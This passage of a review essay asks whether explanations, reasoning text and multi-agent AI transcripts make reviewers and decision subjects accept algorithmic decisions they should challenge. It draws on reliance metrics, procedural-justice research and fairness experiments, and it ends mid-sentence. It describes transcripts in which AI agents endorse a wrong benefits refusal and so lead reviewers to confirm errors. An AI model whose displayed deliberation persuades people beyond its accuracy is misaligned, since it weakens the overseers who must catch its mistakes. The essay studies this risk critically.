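# Do displays of deliberation make people accept algorithmic decisions they should question?

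## The question, the measures and the tests that could answer it

Algorithmic decision systems make or recommend decisions about people, for example on loans, welfare benefits or medical treatment. Many now present some process along with the result. A user may see the factors behind a credit score, the step-by-step text a language model produces before its answer, or a transcript in which several AI agents discuss a case. These are deliberative displays, meaning anything a screen presents as the process behind a decision. Designers usually cite transparency as their reason for adding them. Whether these displays also lead people to accept decisions they should challenge is a separate, empirical question.

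A reviewer in a benefits office might have to confirm or overturn the decisions of such a system. The system refuses one applicant on the ground that their income is above the limit. The reviewer notices a large deposit in March, wonders whether the system has counted a one-off payment as regular income, and is inclined to ask for more documents. In a second version of the case, the file and the refusal are the same, but a transcript appears underneath. One AI agent adds up the deposits, another asks whether the March payment will recur, a third replies that the assessment followed the standard rules, and all three endorse the refusal. This time the reviewer confirms it without asking for more documents.

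A display like this can raise acceptance in three ways. First, the discussion may improve the decision. Agents that check each other's work may catch mistakes before a refusal reaches the office, so the reviewer accepts more refusals because more of them are right. Second, the transcript may help the reviewer judge the decision, for example by pointing to a bank entry that shows the payment arriving every month. Third, the transcript may persuade the reviewer whether or not the decision is right. Three agents considered the doubt and agreed, which looks like diligence, and the reviewer would be just as reassured if the refusal were wrong. Only this third effect is a cause for worry. It can occur alongside the other two, since a transcript may contain a useful fact and still make the reviewer trust the refusal more than that fact justifies.

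### Decision subjects and reviewers

The applicant in this example is a decision subject, the person the decision is about. Decision subjects normally see only that one decision and can do little except live with it or appeal. For them, acceptance means endorsing the decision or not contesting it. They may also have good reason to accept an outcome they dislike, because people accept outcomes more readily when they think the procedure was fair (the fair process effect).

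A reviewer is the person who can accept or override an algorithm's decision or advice. Reviewers see many cases, mostly other people's, and should not let a wrong outcome stand because the procedure looks fair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. In this account, overseeing is a role that the system's user can also fill. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool is also overseeing it when overriding one of its findings. To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it.

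Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A persuasive display of deliberation could have much the same result in a different way, because reviewers would keep full authority to override decisions but stop finding reasons to do so.

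### Why reported trust is not enough

A display's effect on whether people say they trust a system can differ from its effect on whether they follow the system's advice. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that much of the later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

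In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, argues for keeping questionnaire measures of trust separate from observed measures of reliance.

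A stronger correlation would not solve the problem, because people who often follow a system may also follow it when it is wrong. Trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability, is a somewhat better measure. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust". But a reviewer who correctly believes that a system is right four times in five has well-calibrated trust and may still have no idea which of its decisions are wrong.

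Lee and See also explain why a visible process would affect trust. They distinguish information about performance (what the automation does), purpose (why its designers built it) and process (how it operates), and suggest that people tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and which seem capable of achieving their goals. A deliberative display supplies process information, but it can make an algorithm seem capable whether its decision is right or wrong.

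### A worked example

Suppose the benefits reviewer checks 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong one always corrects it. The invented figures below compare the reviewer's work with and without transcripts.

| | Decision alone | Decision with transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong decisions accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
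| Agreement with the system | 82 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 82 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |

Agreement rises by eight decisions, but accuracy stays the same because the reviewer accepts four more right decisions and four more wrong ones. Over-reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong, rises from 10 cases to 14. Discrimination here means the acceptance rate for correct advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, not unequal treatment of groups. A reviewer who accepted everything, or who tossed a coin, would score zero on average. In this case, discrimination falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

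Neither agreement nor accuracy alone would have revealed this. Ninety acceptances could include all 80 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 90%, or 70 right decisions and all 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range of possible accuracy for any combination of system accuracy and acceptance rate. They also point out that two interventions can have the same effect on accuracy while one makes people override more often and the other less. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. In a benefits office, wrongly overturning a sound refusal costs public money, while confirming an unsound one may leave a household without income. The reviewer is there largely to prevent the second kind of harm.

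In the example, the share of overrides that are correct rises slightly with the transcript, from 10 of 18 (56%) to 6 of 10 (60%). But the reviewer overrides far fewer decisions, so the share of wrong decisions caught drops from half to 30%.

A lower discrimination score can have two sources, and it helps to separate them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people tell a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, follow them. They call the rate at which people follow correct advice the hit rate (H) and the rate at which people follow wrong advice the false alarm rate (F), and compute two quantities:

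d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The value d′ measures the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, and c measures the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Negative values of c indicate a leaning towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues apply the rates to cases where person and AI disagree, but the same arithmetic works for all 100 decisions in the example. The transcript lowers d′ from 1.28 to 1.12 and moves c from −0.64 to −1.08. If the reviewer's ability had stayed the same while acceptance of right decisions rose to 95%, the reviewer would have accepted about 13 wrong decisions. So roughly three of the four additional errors come from a greater readiness to accept, and one from a poorer ability to tell the cases apart. The cause makes no difference to the applicants,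 but it matters to a designer because the two problems need different remedies.

### What the person would have decided alone

Agreement also does not distinguish a person who follows the system from one who had reached the same answer independently, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. Many researchers therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the advice, and ask for a final answer. They can then compute the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the advice. This fraction does not measure whether people were right to switch.

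Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that settle this point. Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice. Later studies, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), therefore count four outcomes: a person who was wrong either switches to correct advice or does not, and a person who was right either resists wrong advice or accepts it.

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

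RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefits reviewer, working alone, would have agreed with 64 of the system's 80 right decisions and 6 of its 20 wrong ones, and never abandons an answer that the system shares. To reach 72 and 10 acceptances, the reviewer must switch in 8 of the 16 other cases where the system was right and 4 of the 14 where it was wrong. That gives a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.71. With the transcript, RAIR rises to 0.75 and RSR falls to 0.43. Six of the wrong decisions would have passed anyway, because the reviewer's first answer contained the same mistake as the system's. The transcript doubles the number of errors that the reviewer would have avoided alone, from 4 to 8. Schemmer and colleagues reserve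 the term over-reliance for these errors.

RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and that first answer may anchor the final one. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the advice appears. The benefits reviewer, for example, sees the refusal on opening the file. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 asked for a first answer. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, so applying RAIR and RSR results to professional reviewers requires extrapolation.

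### Three tests

Because better deliberation might explain higher acceptance, researchers give the same decisions to randomly assigned groups and show only some of them a transcript or explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for instance, participants in every condition judged the same four problems, so differences between groups could not come from the difficulty of the problems. Displays with several advisers are harder to control. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) compared one, three and five AI advisers, using only models that were right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases. This made the individual advisers equally accurate, but a majority can be more accurate than any of its members when they make different mistakes. Participants may therefore have some reason to follow a larger panel more often.

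Fixed decisions are of little use if nearly all of them are right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that when a system is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer do well and every kind of explanation looks harmless. Researchers therefore deliberately include known errors. Schemmer and colleagues used an adviser that was 86% accurate, but chose their 16 test cases so that its advice was wrong in half of them. Without this selection, each participant would have seen about two errors, too few to show much about their ability to catch them.

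Planted errors should be difficult but possible to detect. If participants can easily solve the problem themselves, they will not need the display, and the experiment will not show its effect. But missing an error that follows no recognisable pattern is not a failure of judgment. The error rate is also artificial. People who see a mistake in every second case may grow suspicious in a way that an official who sees one in fifty does not, so these experiments are more reliable for comparing displays than for predicting how many errors an office will miss.

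Even when a study fixes the decisions and plants errors, a rise in acceptance could come from the content of the display or from the mere presence of something that resembles reasoning. Separating the two requires comparing a real display with an empty one. The empty version may be a placebo explanation, text in the form of an explanation that gives no information about the decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a subtler substitute. One group of cases had no written explanation, another had the explanation generated for that case, and a third had an explanation generated for a different case, which kept the style but removed the relevance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found very few studies of explainable AI that include such comparisons.

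If the empty display raises acceptance as much as the real one, the form alone is enough to persuade people. A larger effect from the real display is harder to interpret, because specific and relevant content can mislead too. For example, a transcript may cite the applicant's actual deposits but contain a wrong conclusion drawn from them. Researchers therefore need to check whether the real display raises acceptance of right decisions more than acceptance of wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests for this difference directly, and cautions that people can rely on advice more appropriately overall without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

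## Process and acceptance in human institutions

Research on courts, workplaces and government offices is the source of the expectation that people accept a decision more readily when they can see that it followed a proper process. Since the 1970s, social psychologists have studied procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority makes a decision rather than the fairness of the outcome.

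Officials in New Jersey discovered by accident how much procedure matters to people. In the 1980s they tried to relieve crowded civil courts by sending car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, which meant short, informal hearings and non-binding results. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research on procedural fairness, reports that cases then took longer to close because the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, not trials. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

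### From control to being heard

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, started this line of research with experiments on simulated disputes. They distinguished two kinds of control that the parties to a dispute can have. Process control is the ability to influence what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and decision control is the ability to shape the outcome directly. In bargaining, the parties have both. In mediation, they keep decision control but give some process control to the mediator. In an adversarial trial, they present their own cases and someone else decides, while in a purely inquisitorial procedure, one official investigates and decides.

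Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of resolving them. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that participants would not pick a system because it was familiar. A strong majority still chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between adversarial hearings and mediation. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, which was that people who have to give up control over the decision want control over the process because it improves their prospects.

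Their experiments also showed that a procedure can seem fair without being the best way to establish the facts. When each party had a representative, the evidence presented was a more biased selection of the available facts than when a neutral third party assembled it.

*Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) describes how Gerald Leventhal broadened the idea of fair procedure in 1980. Leventhal's six rules require a procedure to be consistent across people and over time, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the concerns of those affected, and ethical. People affected by a decision can usually tell whether an official listened to them, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the official had accurate information or treated other people the same way.

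In the late 1980s Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why people value being heard. People depend on groups and authorities that could exploit or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. They judge from a procedure whether the authority is neutral, whether they can trust it, and whether it regards them as full members of the group. On this relational account, voice (the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker) matters even if it doesn't affect the outcome, because being listened to is a mark of respect. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found support for this in several countries. People's sense of their standing and of the authority's good intentions appeared to account for the effect of voice on their fairness judgments. MacCoun also cites studies in which procedure mattered more to people who identified strongly with the group.

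Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley directly tested the two explanations in 1990. They gave students a simulated job in which the experimenter set the workload, and randomly assigned them to three conditions. One group had no chance to comment. A second group heard a tentative, demanding work schedule and gave their views before the experimenter announced an easier one. The experimenter told the third group that the schedule was final, invited their comments anyway, listened, and then repeated the same schedule.

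The third group, which spoke after the decision, judged the procedure significantly fairer than the group that had no say, though less fair than the group that spoke before the decision. If voice mattered only as a means of influence, speaking after the decision should have made the procedure seem no fairer than having no say. The gap between the two groups that spoke is hard to interpret, because those who spoke early also got a lighter workload. But the students who spoke after the decision gained nothing by it. They also reported having more control than the students who had no say, although the experimenter had just told them that they had none. Lind and his co-authors were uneasy about this result. They reasoned that if voice makes a procedure seem fairer even when the authority openly says it can have no influence, it should do so even more when the authority hides this.

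### Evidence from courts and public agencies

Field studies have found that judging a procedure fair is closely associated with accepting its outcome. Lind and colleagues pooled data on civil litigants in non-binding arbitration in nine US states. The litigants could reject the award and go to trial, so their choice was a behavioural measure of acceptance. Acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

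Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Willingness to accept the outcome was associated much more strongly with seeing the authority as trustworthy (coefficient 0.46) and with fair treatment (0.32) than with the fairness of the outcome (0.09). For a direct measure of compliance, however, all three coefficients were between 0.06 and 0.12. To explain this, Tyler and Huo argued that fear of punishment can make people comply without accepting the decision.

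In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 studies and found that procedure typically matters more when the outcome is poor. This pattern is the core of the fair process effect and explains why the effect interests any authority that has to disappoint people. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also note that people's satisfaction with a particular result depends more on the outcome, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure.

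Most of the field evidence is correlational, so it may reflect people who accept a decision for other reasons and afterwards describe the procedure as fair. MacCoun considers the overall case for a causal effect strong because laboratory experiments, which manipulate the procedure directly, find effects in the same direction. However, the field studies alone cannot show how large the effect is.

### When people cannot judge the outcome

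Kees van den Bos and Allan Lind developed fairness heuristic theory to explain when people rely on procedure. They assume that people who give an authority power over them want to know whether it is trustworthy. People judge this from how the authority treats them and what it gives them, using whichever information they have. Someone who cannot tell whether an outcome is fair will rely on the fairness of the procedure instead.

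The theory predicts that voice matters less when people have something to compare their outcome with. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) tested this in *How do I judge my outcome* by varying whether participants knew what another person had received. Voice had a weaker effect on those who knew. In other experiments, the effect shrank when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, and when they learned the outcome before learning about the procedure. MacCoun points out that the effect rarely disappeared, and that hardly anyone has measured how often these conditions occur outside the laboratory.

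In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, the fairness of a criminal trial influenced how people evaluated the verdict when the case was ambiguous. But when participants had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair even when the court had conducted the trial properly. Skitka attributes this to the strength of people's moral convictions. However, these participants could also check the verdict without relying on the procedure, which most people cannot do.

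In *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens’ Reactions*, Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind (2014) observe that most people find it difficult to judge an official decision on its merits, because they know little about how the authority handled similar cases or why it decided as it did. Their evidence comes from a Dutch programme in which officials telephoned citizens who had filed an objection or were about to receive a negative decision. Across several hundred cases, people who felt more fairly treated were more satisfied with the outcome and trusted the government more. Both associations were stronger when the decision went against them. But the calls were also meant to find solutions, so some citizens may have rated their treatment highly because the conversation solved their problem.

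Most algorithmic decisions put people in the same position. A refused loan applicant, for example, cannot see how the system treated similar applicants and usually has no way to check its prediction. If fairness heuristic theory is right, signs of a careful process should influence people most under these conditions.

### How much procedure adds to a preferred outcome

The arbitration and police studies measured how fair people thought a procedure was. An authority can only change the procedure itself, which may not change how fair people think it is. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) tested the whole sequence, from the actual procedure to perceived fairness to acceptance, in 27 experiments in Sweden.

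Eighteen of the experiments used written scenarios, such as a proposal to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers asked participants which outcome they preferred, then varied who made the decision and what it was. In the other nine, they gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or to keep for a class celebration, and varied how the class reached its decision. Participants in all 27 experiments rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

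A procedure's total effect on acceptance is A × B + E, where A is its effect on perceived fairness, B is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, and E is any effect on acceptance that bypasses perceived fairness. In the first experiment, replacing an expert decision with a referendum had a total effect of 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011, or about 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome had a total effect of 0.397, roughly four times as large. The table also includes an experiment in which an expert decided how the class would use the money, and only some students could discuss the options beforehand.

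| Effect | Referendum instead of experts (312 adults) | Discussion before an expert decision (118 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.166 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.266 |
| Procedure on acceptance, total | 0.097 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Preferred outcome on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.297 |
| Preferred outcome on acceptance, total | 0.397 | 0.177 |

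In the classroom experiment, the chance to speak made the process seem fairer but did not detectably increase acceptance. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 118 students, and the true effect could be almost as large as that of the referendum. Getting the preferred outcome had a significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. In 25 of the 27, people who got the outcome they wanted also judged the process to be fairer. This helps explain the high coefficients in the earlier surveys, since part of what people report as procedural fairness is satisfaction with the result.

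Two features of these experiments limit how far they contradict the older research. First, their estimates average over winners and losers, while the fair process effect should be concentrated among losers. About half the participants lost, so even if the referendum affected only them, its effect on them would be about 0.19, still only half the effect of getting the preferred outcome. Second, the experiments concern policies that affect many people at once. Esaiasson and his co-authors caution that procedure may matter more when an authority decides about one person, as a benefits office does.

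The participants also knew exactly what they wanted and whether they had got it. An applicant who is refused a loan knows that too, and should be harder to win over with procedure than a reviewer, who has no stake in the outcome. The Swedish results are therefore weak evidence of how a display of process would affect reviewers.

### When voice backfires

Robert Folger, one of the first psychologists to study voice, also described a frustration effect, in which people who have had their say and still receive a poor outcome can be more resentful than people who were never consulted. The effect is most likely when people come to see the consultation as a sham, for example because the poor outcomes continue or their peers also call the result unfair. Researchers have observed it much less often than the fair process effect.

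This seems to conflict with the 1990 experiment, in which students judged the procedure fairer even though they knew their comments could change nothing. This may be because the experimenter never promised them any influence. People have reason to feel deceived when an authority invites comments as if they mattered and then ignores them. If that is the reason for the difference, a sham hearing can raise acceptance while people believe in it and lower it once they find out.

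In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance for their decisions by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided citizens were convinced that the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the decision were hard to convince.

The effect of a fair procedure also depends on prior trust. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly only when the procedure and the outcome were both poor, so a fair procedure softened a bad result. People who distrusted it reacted especially well only when both were good, so a fair procedure did little to make up for a bad result. Grootelaar and Van den Bos (2018), in *How litigants in Dutch courtrooms come to trust judges*, likewise argue that the link between perceived procedural justice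 and trust in judges varies with litigants' concerns about the outcome. When an institution gives people bad news, a fair-looking procedure therefore helps it most if they already trust it, whether or not the news is justified.

### Reasonable acceptance and pacification

Courts have taken up this research as practical advice. A *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* of Court Review, the journal of the American Judges Association, opens with a white paper that calls procedural fairness "a key ingredient in public satisfaction". Among critics, Ronald Cohen warned in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their staff, may offer limited participation to secure loyalty. Craig Haney argued in a 1991 essay, "Let Them Eat Due Process", that the American preoccupation with procedure distracts from large social inequalities. Dennis Fox objected that psychologists too readily treat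 the legitimacy of legal authorities as something to increase.

MacCoun, who calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, shares some of this concern. In one case MacCoun describes, lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

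Procedural justice researchers have shown what makes people accept decisions, but have largely declined to say whether that acceptance is justified. Tyler describes the research as neutral on whether people ought to be satisfied with legal authorities, and van den Bos and colleagues set aside the question of whether citizens' impressions match legal standards of justice.

There are at least three reasons to accept a decision because of its procedure. The first is that the procedure may be evidence that the decision is right. Someone who cannot check the outcome can sensibly rely on this evidence, but only if the features of the procedure they can see make errors less likely. An official can be polite, for example, and still be working from the wrong file.

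A fair procedure can also settle a disagreement when no answer would seem correct to everyone. Esaiasson and his co-authors, despite their findings, defend agreement on procedures as a civilised way to make collective decisions, since somebody has to lose. This argument is weaker for questions of fact. Thibaut and Walker thought that adversarial procedures suit conflicts of interest and that inquisitorial ones suit conflicts about the truth. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, but whether an applicant's income exceeds a legal limit is mostly a question of fact. A hearing that does nothing to establish that income gives no reason to think a refusal is correct.

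Finally, a hearing can show respect, as Lind and Tyler emphasise. The students who spoke after the decision may have been right to feel better treated than those who had no say. Respectful treatment gives an applicant reason to think well of the official, but no reason to drop an appeal against a mistaken refusal.

MacCoun suggests distinguishing reasonable acceptance from manipulation by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it really determines outcomes. The researcher does not have to decide which outcomes are just, only whether people have a distorted view of what is happening. In the courtroom example, the answer depends on whether the plaintiff thought the judge was weighing her claim. If she knew that the settlement was already fixed and only wanted someone in authority to hear her, she got what she wanted. If she took the hearing for a judgment on her case, she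 agreed because of a false belief that the judge had encouraged. Telling people the truth may not be enough to prevent such beliefs, since students in the 1990 experiment who had heard that the decision was final still reported more control than those who had no say.

It is also unclear whether people's views of a procedure should count more before or after the decision. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people beforehand prefer the procedure likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judge it by how well they were treated. MacCoun sees a case for either view, since the later judgment may be a way of coming to terms with a loss or may reflect actual experience of the procedure. An authority that surveys people only after the decision will learn about their treatment but very little about whether the procedure served their original aim.

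*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, argues that a legal system should normally choose moral credibility, its reputation for just results, over the legitimacy that comes from procedures people regard as fair, if it can pursue only one. This is a claim about what a system should aim for, and such cases are uncommon because most systems can pursue both.

Because reviewers check other people's cases, they can rely on procedure only as evidence that a decision is right. They should therefore give weight to a record of deliberation only to the extent that that kind of deliberation makes errors less likely or helps expose them.

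## Surveys and vignette experiments with people subject to algorithmic decisions

Since the late 2010s, researchers have borrowed questionnaires from procedural justice research to study what makes an algorithm's decision seem fair to the person it concerns. Most run vignette experiments, in which participants read a short description of a case and rate it. Researchers can test whether a display raises perceived fairness by changing one part of the description, such as whether an applicant receives an explanation, while keeping the decision the same. However, the Swedish classroom experiment showed that perceived fairness is not the same as acceptance.

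### Explanations and perceived justice

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation. An input-influence explanation lists the factors in a decision and how strongly each counted for or against the person. A sensitivity explanation gives the changes that would have altered the result, such as a higher income. A case-based explanation describes the most similar earlier case, and a demographic explanation gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation. The scenarios included loans, promotions and car insurance, and all ended badly for the person.

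The researchers first asked 19 people to think aloud about such cases. Some objected to any judgment based on group statistics, which one called "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others approved of a refusal if the explanation included something the person could do differently. One participant thought a bank was right to reject an applicant because it also told him that he would have been approved with a higher income or a smaller loan.

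In an online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases, with either a single style of explanation throughout or none. The style made little difference to their ratings. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same case, their ratings differed clearly, and case-based explanations were usually rated worst. Most real applicants get one explanation from one lender, so the first result probably better reflects practice. The reported tests appear to compare the four styles only with one another, so they may not show whether any explanation is better than none.

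In early trials by Binns and colleagues, people tended to read questions about justice as questions about whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers added a separate question about agreement, but finding the process fair still had a correlation of 0.69 with finding the outcome deserved, compared with 0.40 between understanding the process and finding it fair. A high rating for a procedure may therefore partly reflect the respondent's agreement with the decision.

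### Transparency and control over the outcome

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied a real but small decision about how to divide snacks and drinks that participants could take home. The 71 participants, in 23 groups, assigned points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm divided the items among them. Participants rated the fairness of the result after seeing the division, again after seeing an explanation of it, and again after a chance to change it.

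The first part of the explanation set out the algorithm's rules step by step, and participants said in interviews that this alone did not make the result seem fair. The second part, a table of everyone's points and items, had mixed effects. Some participants stopped feeling sorry for a group member once they saw that this person had wanted the items they themselves disliked. Others had been happy with their share but thought the result less fair once they saw that someone else had received items worth far fewer points. The table let people tell whether the division was even, at least by their own standard of equality. None of the other experiments comes closer to showing that a display helps decision subjects judge a decision.

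The chance to change the division improved perceived fairness in every group, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives had convinced them there might be no better division. That is a sensible reason to accept a result, because they had looked for improvements and found none. But Lee and colleagues warn that interactive tools can also make a problem look harder than it is and create an illusion of fairness. Every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage included a group discussion, so the discussion may have improved perceived fairness as much as the control did.

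The table had two less welcome effects. Twelve participants blamed unsatisfactory results on how people had assigned their points rather than on the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Yet the designers had chosen what the algorithm would maximise, and a different goal could have produced a different division from the same points. The scores also made people reluctant to overrule the algorithm. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item, but dropped the idea after a third pointed out how much the giver's score would fall.

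### The chance to contest a decision

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied three safeguards separately that regulators often mention together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some versions of the story explained how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. In some, a bank employee checked applications on which the algorithm had low confidence. Kim also had either no right of appeal, a right to submit new information to the same system, or a right to a fresh decision by a different person.

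Explanations strongly improved ratings of the information Kim received, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors did not explain, but had no comparable effect on ratings of the procedure. The right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure, accounting for 14% by the same measure, while the employee's checks made no detectable difference to them. Ratings of the procedure predicted judgments of overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did. Participants seem to have distinguished between hearing the reasons for a decision and being able to challenge it.

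Participants did not think Kim had much of a say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the right to submit new information and −0.65 with the right to a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero.

The two forms of appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness about equally, although they correct different mistakes. New information helps when the bank's file is incomplete, and a fresh decision helps when the algorithm has misjudged a complete file. Participants judged the right to appeal without seeing anyone use it, so a process that rarely overturned decisions might have received the same ratings.

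In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues also found signs that explanations improved ratings most among people who knew little about AI. These people are probably also the least able to notice a flaw in an explanation. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) argues that an explanation may not give people a voice at all if they have no way to contest the decision. It recommends that explanations include the reasons behind developers' choices, such as why they used a particular data source, so that people have grounds for a challenge.

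### Human and machine judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on whether people would accept a hearing from a machine. Participants generally considered AI judges less fair than human ones, which the researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. Giving litigants a hearing made AI proceedings seem fairer, and in some circumstances participants rated a robot court as no less fair than a human court. This suggests that people value human judges partly for the procedure that usually comes with them.

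In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. The mixed procedure narrowed the human–AI fairness gap even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants and partially among others.

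A judge who barely looks at an algorithm's recommendation will catch few of its errors. If minimal scrutiny is enough to make the procedure seem as fair as a human decision, people are responding largely to the presence of a human with authority, whether or not that human improves the decision. A court could then make an algorithm acceptable by adding a judge who does very little to check it.

The bank employee in Kim's case had no such effect, perhaps because the employee saw only low-confidence cases and may never have looked at Kim's, whereas the judge always made the final decision. The loan experiment was also much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect.

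### Panels and juries in content moderation

Social media companies have tried to make their decisions more acceptable by handing some of them to deliberating groups, such as Facebook's Oversight Board. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked US Facebook users to evaluate decisions about whether to take down posts, each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers expected participants to see the panels and juries as more legitimate than the contractors and algorithms, because such groups are more independent of the company.

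Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, but also as more legitimate than juries. In their comments, they tended to prefer group decisions to individual ones and wanted human oversight of algorithms. They valued expertise even when they had little idea what it consisted of.

The researchers assigned the decisions at random, so those attributed to experts were no better on average than the rest. The expert panel's advantage therefore came entirely from its description. Participants read no deliberation, and a transcript might have increased or reduced this advantage, depending on what the experts said.

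Pan and colleagues found that participants' agreement with a decision affected how legitimate it seemed more than any feature of the process did. This matches the Swedish finding that getting the preferred outcome usually matters more to people than the procedure, even though no participant in this study had a post of their own removed. A company can make its decisions seem somewhat more legitimate by appointing a panel, but the gain is small among users who think the panel is wrong.

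### A display for people who lost the vote

Political scientists call the willingness of a vote's losing side to accept the result "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a display of other people's experiences could increase it. Their 181 participants voted on three proposals about work: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

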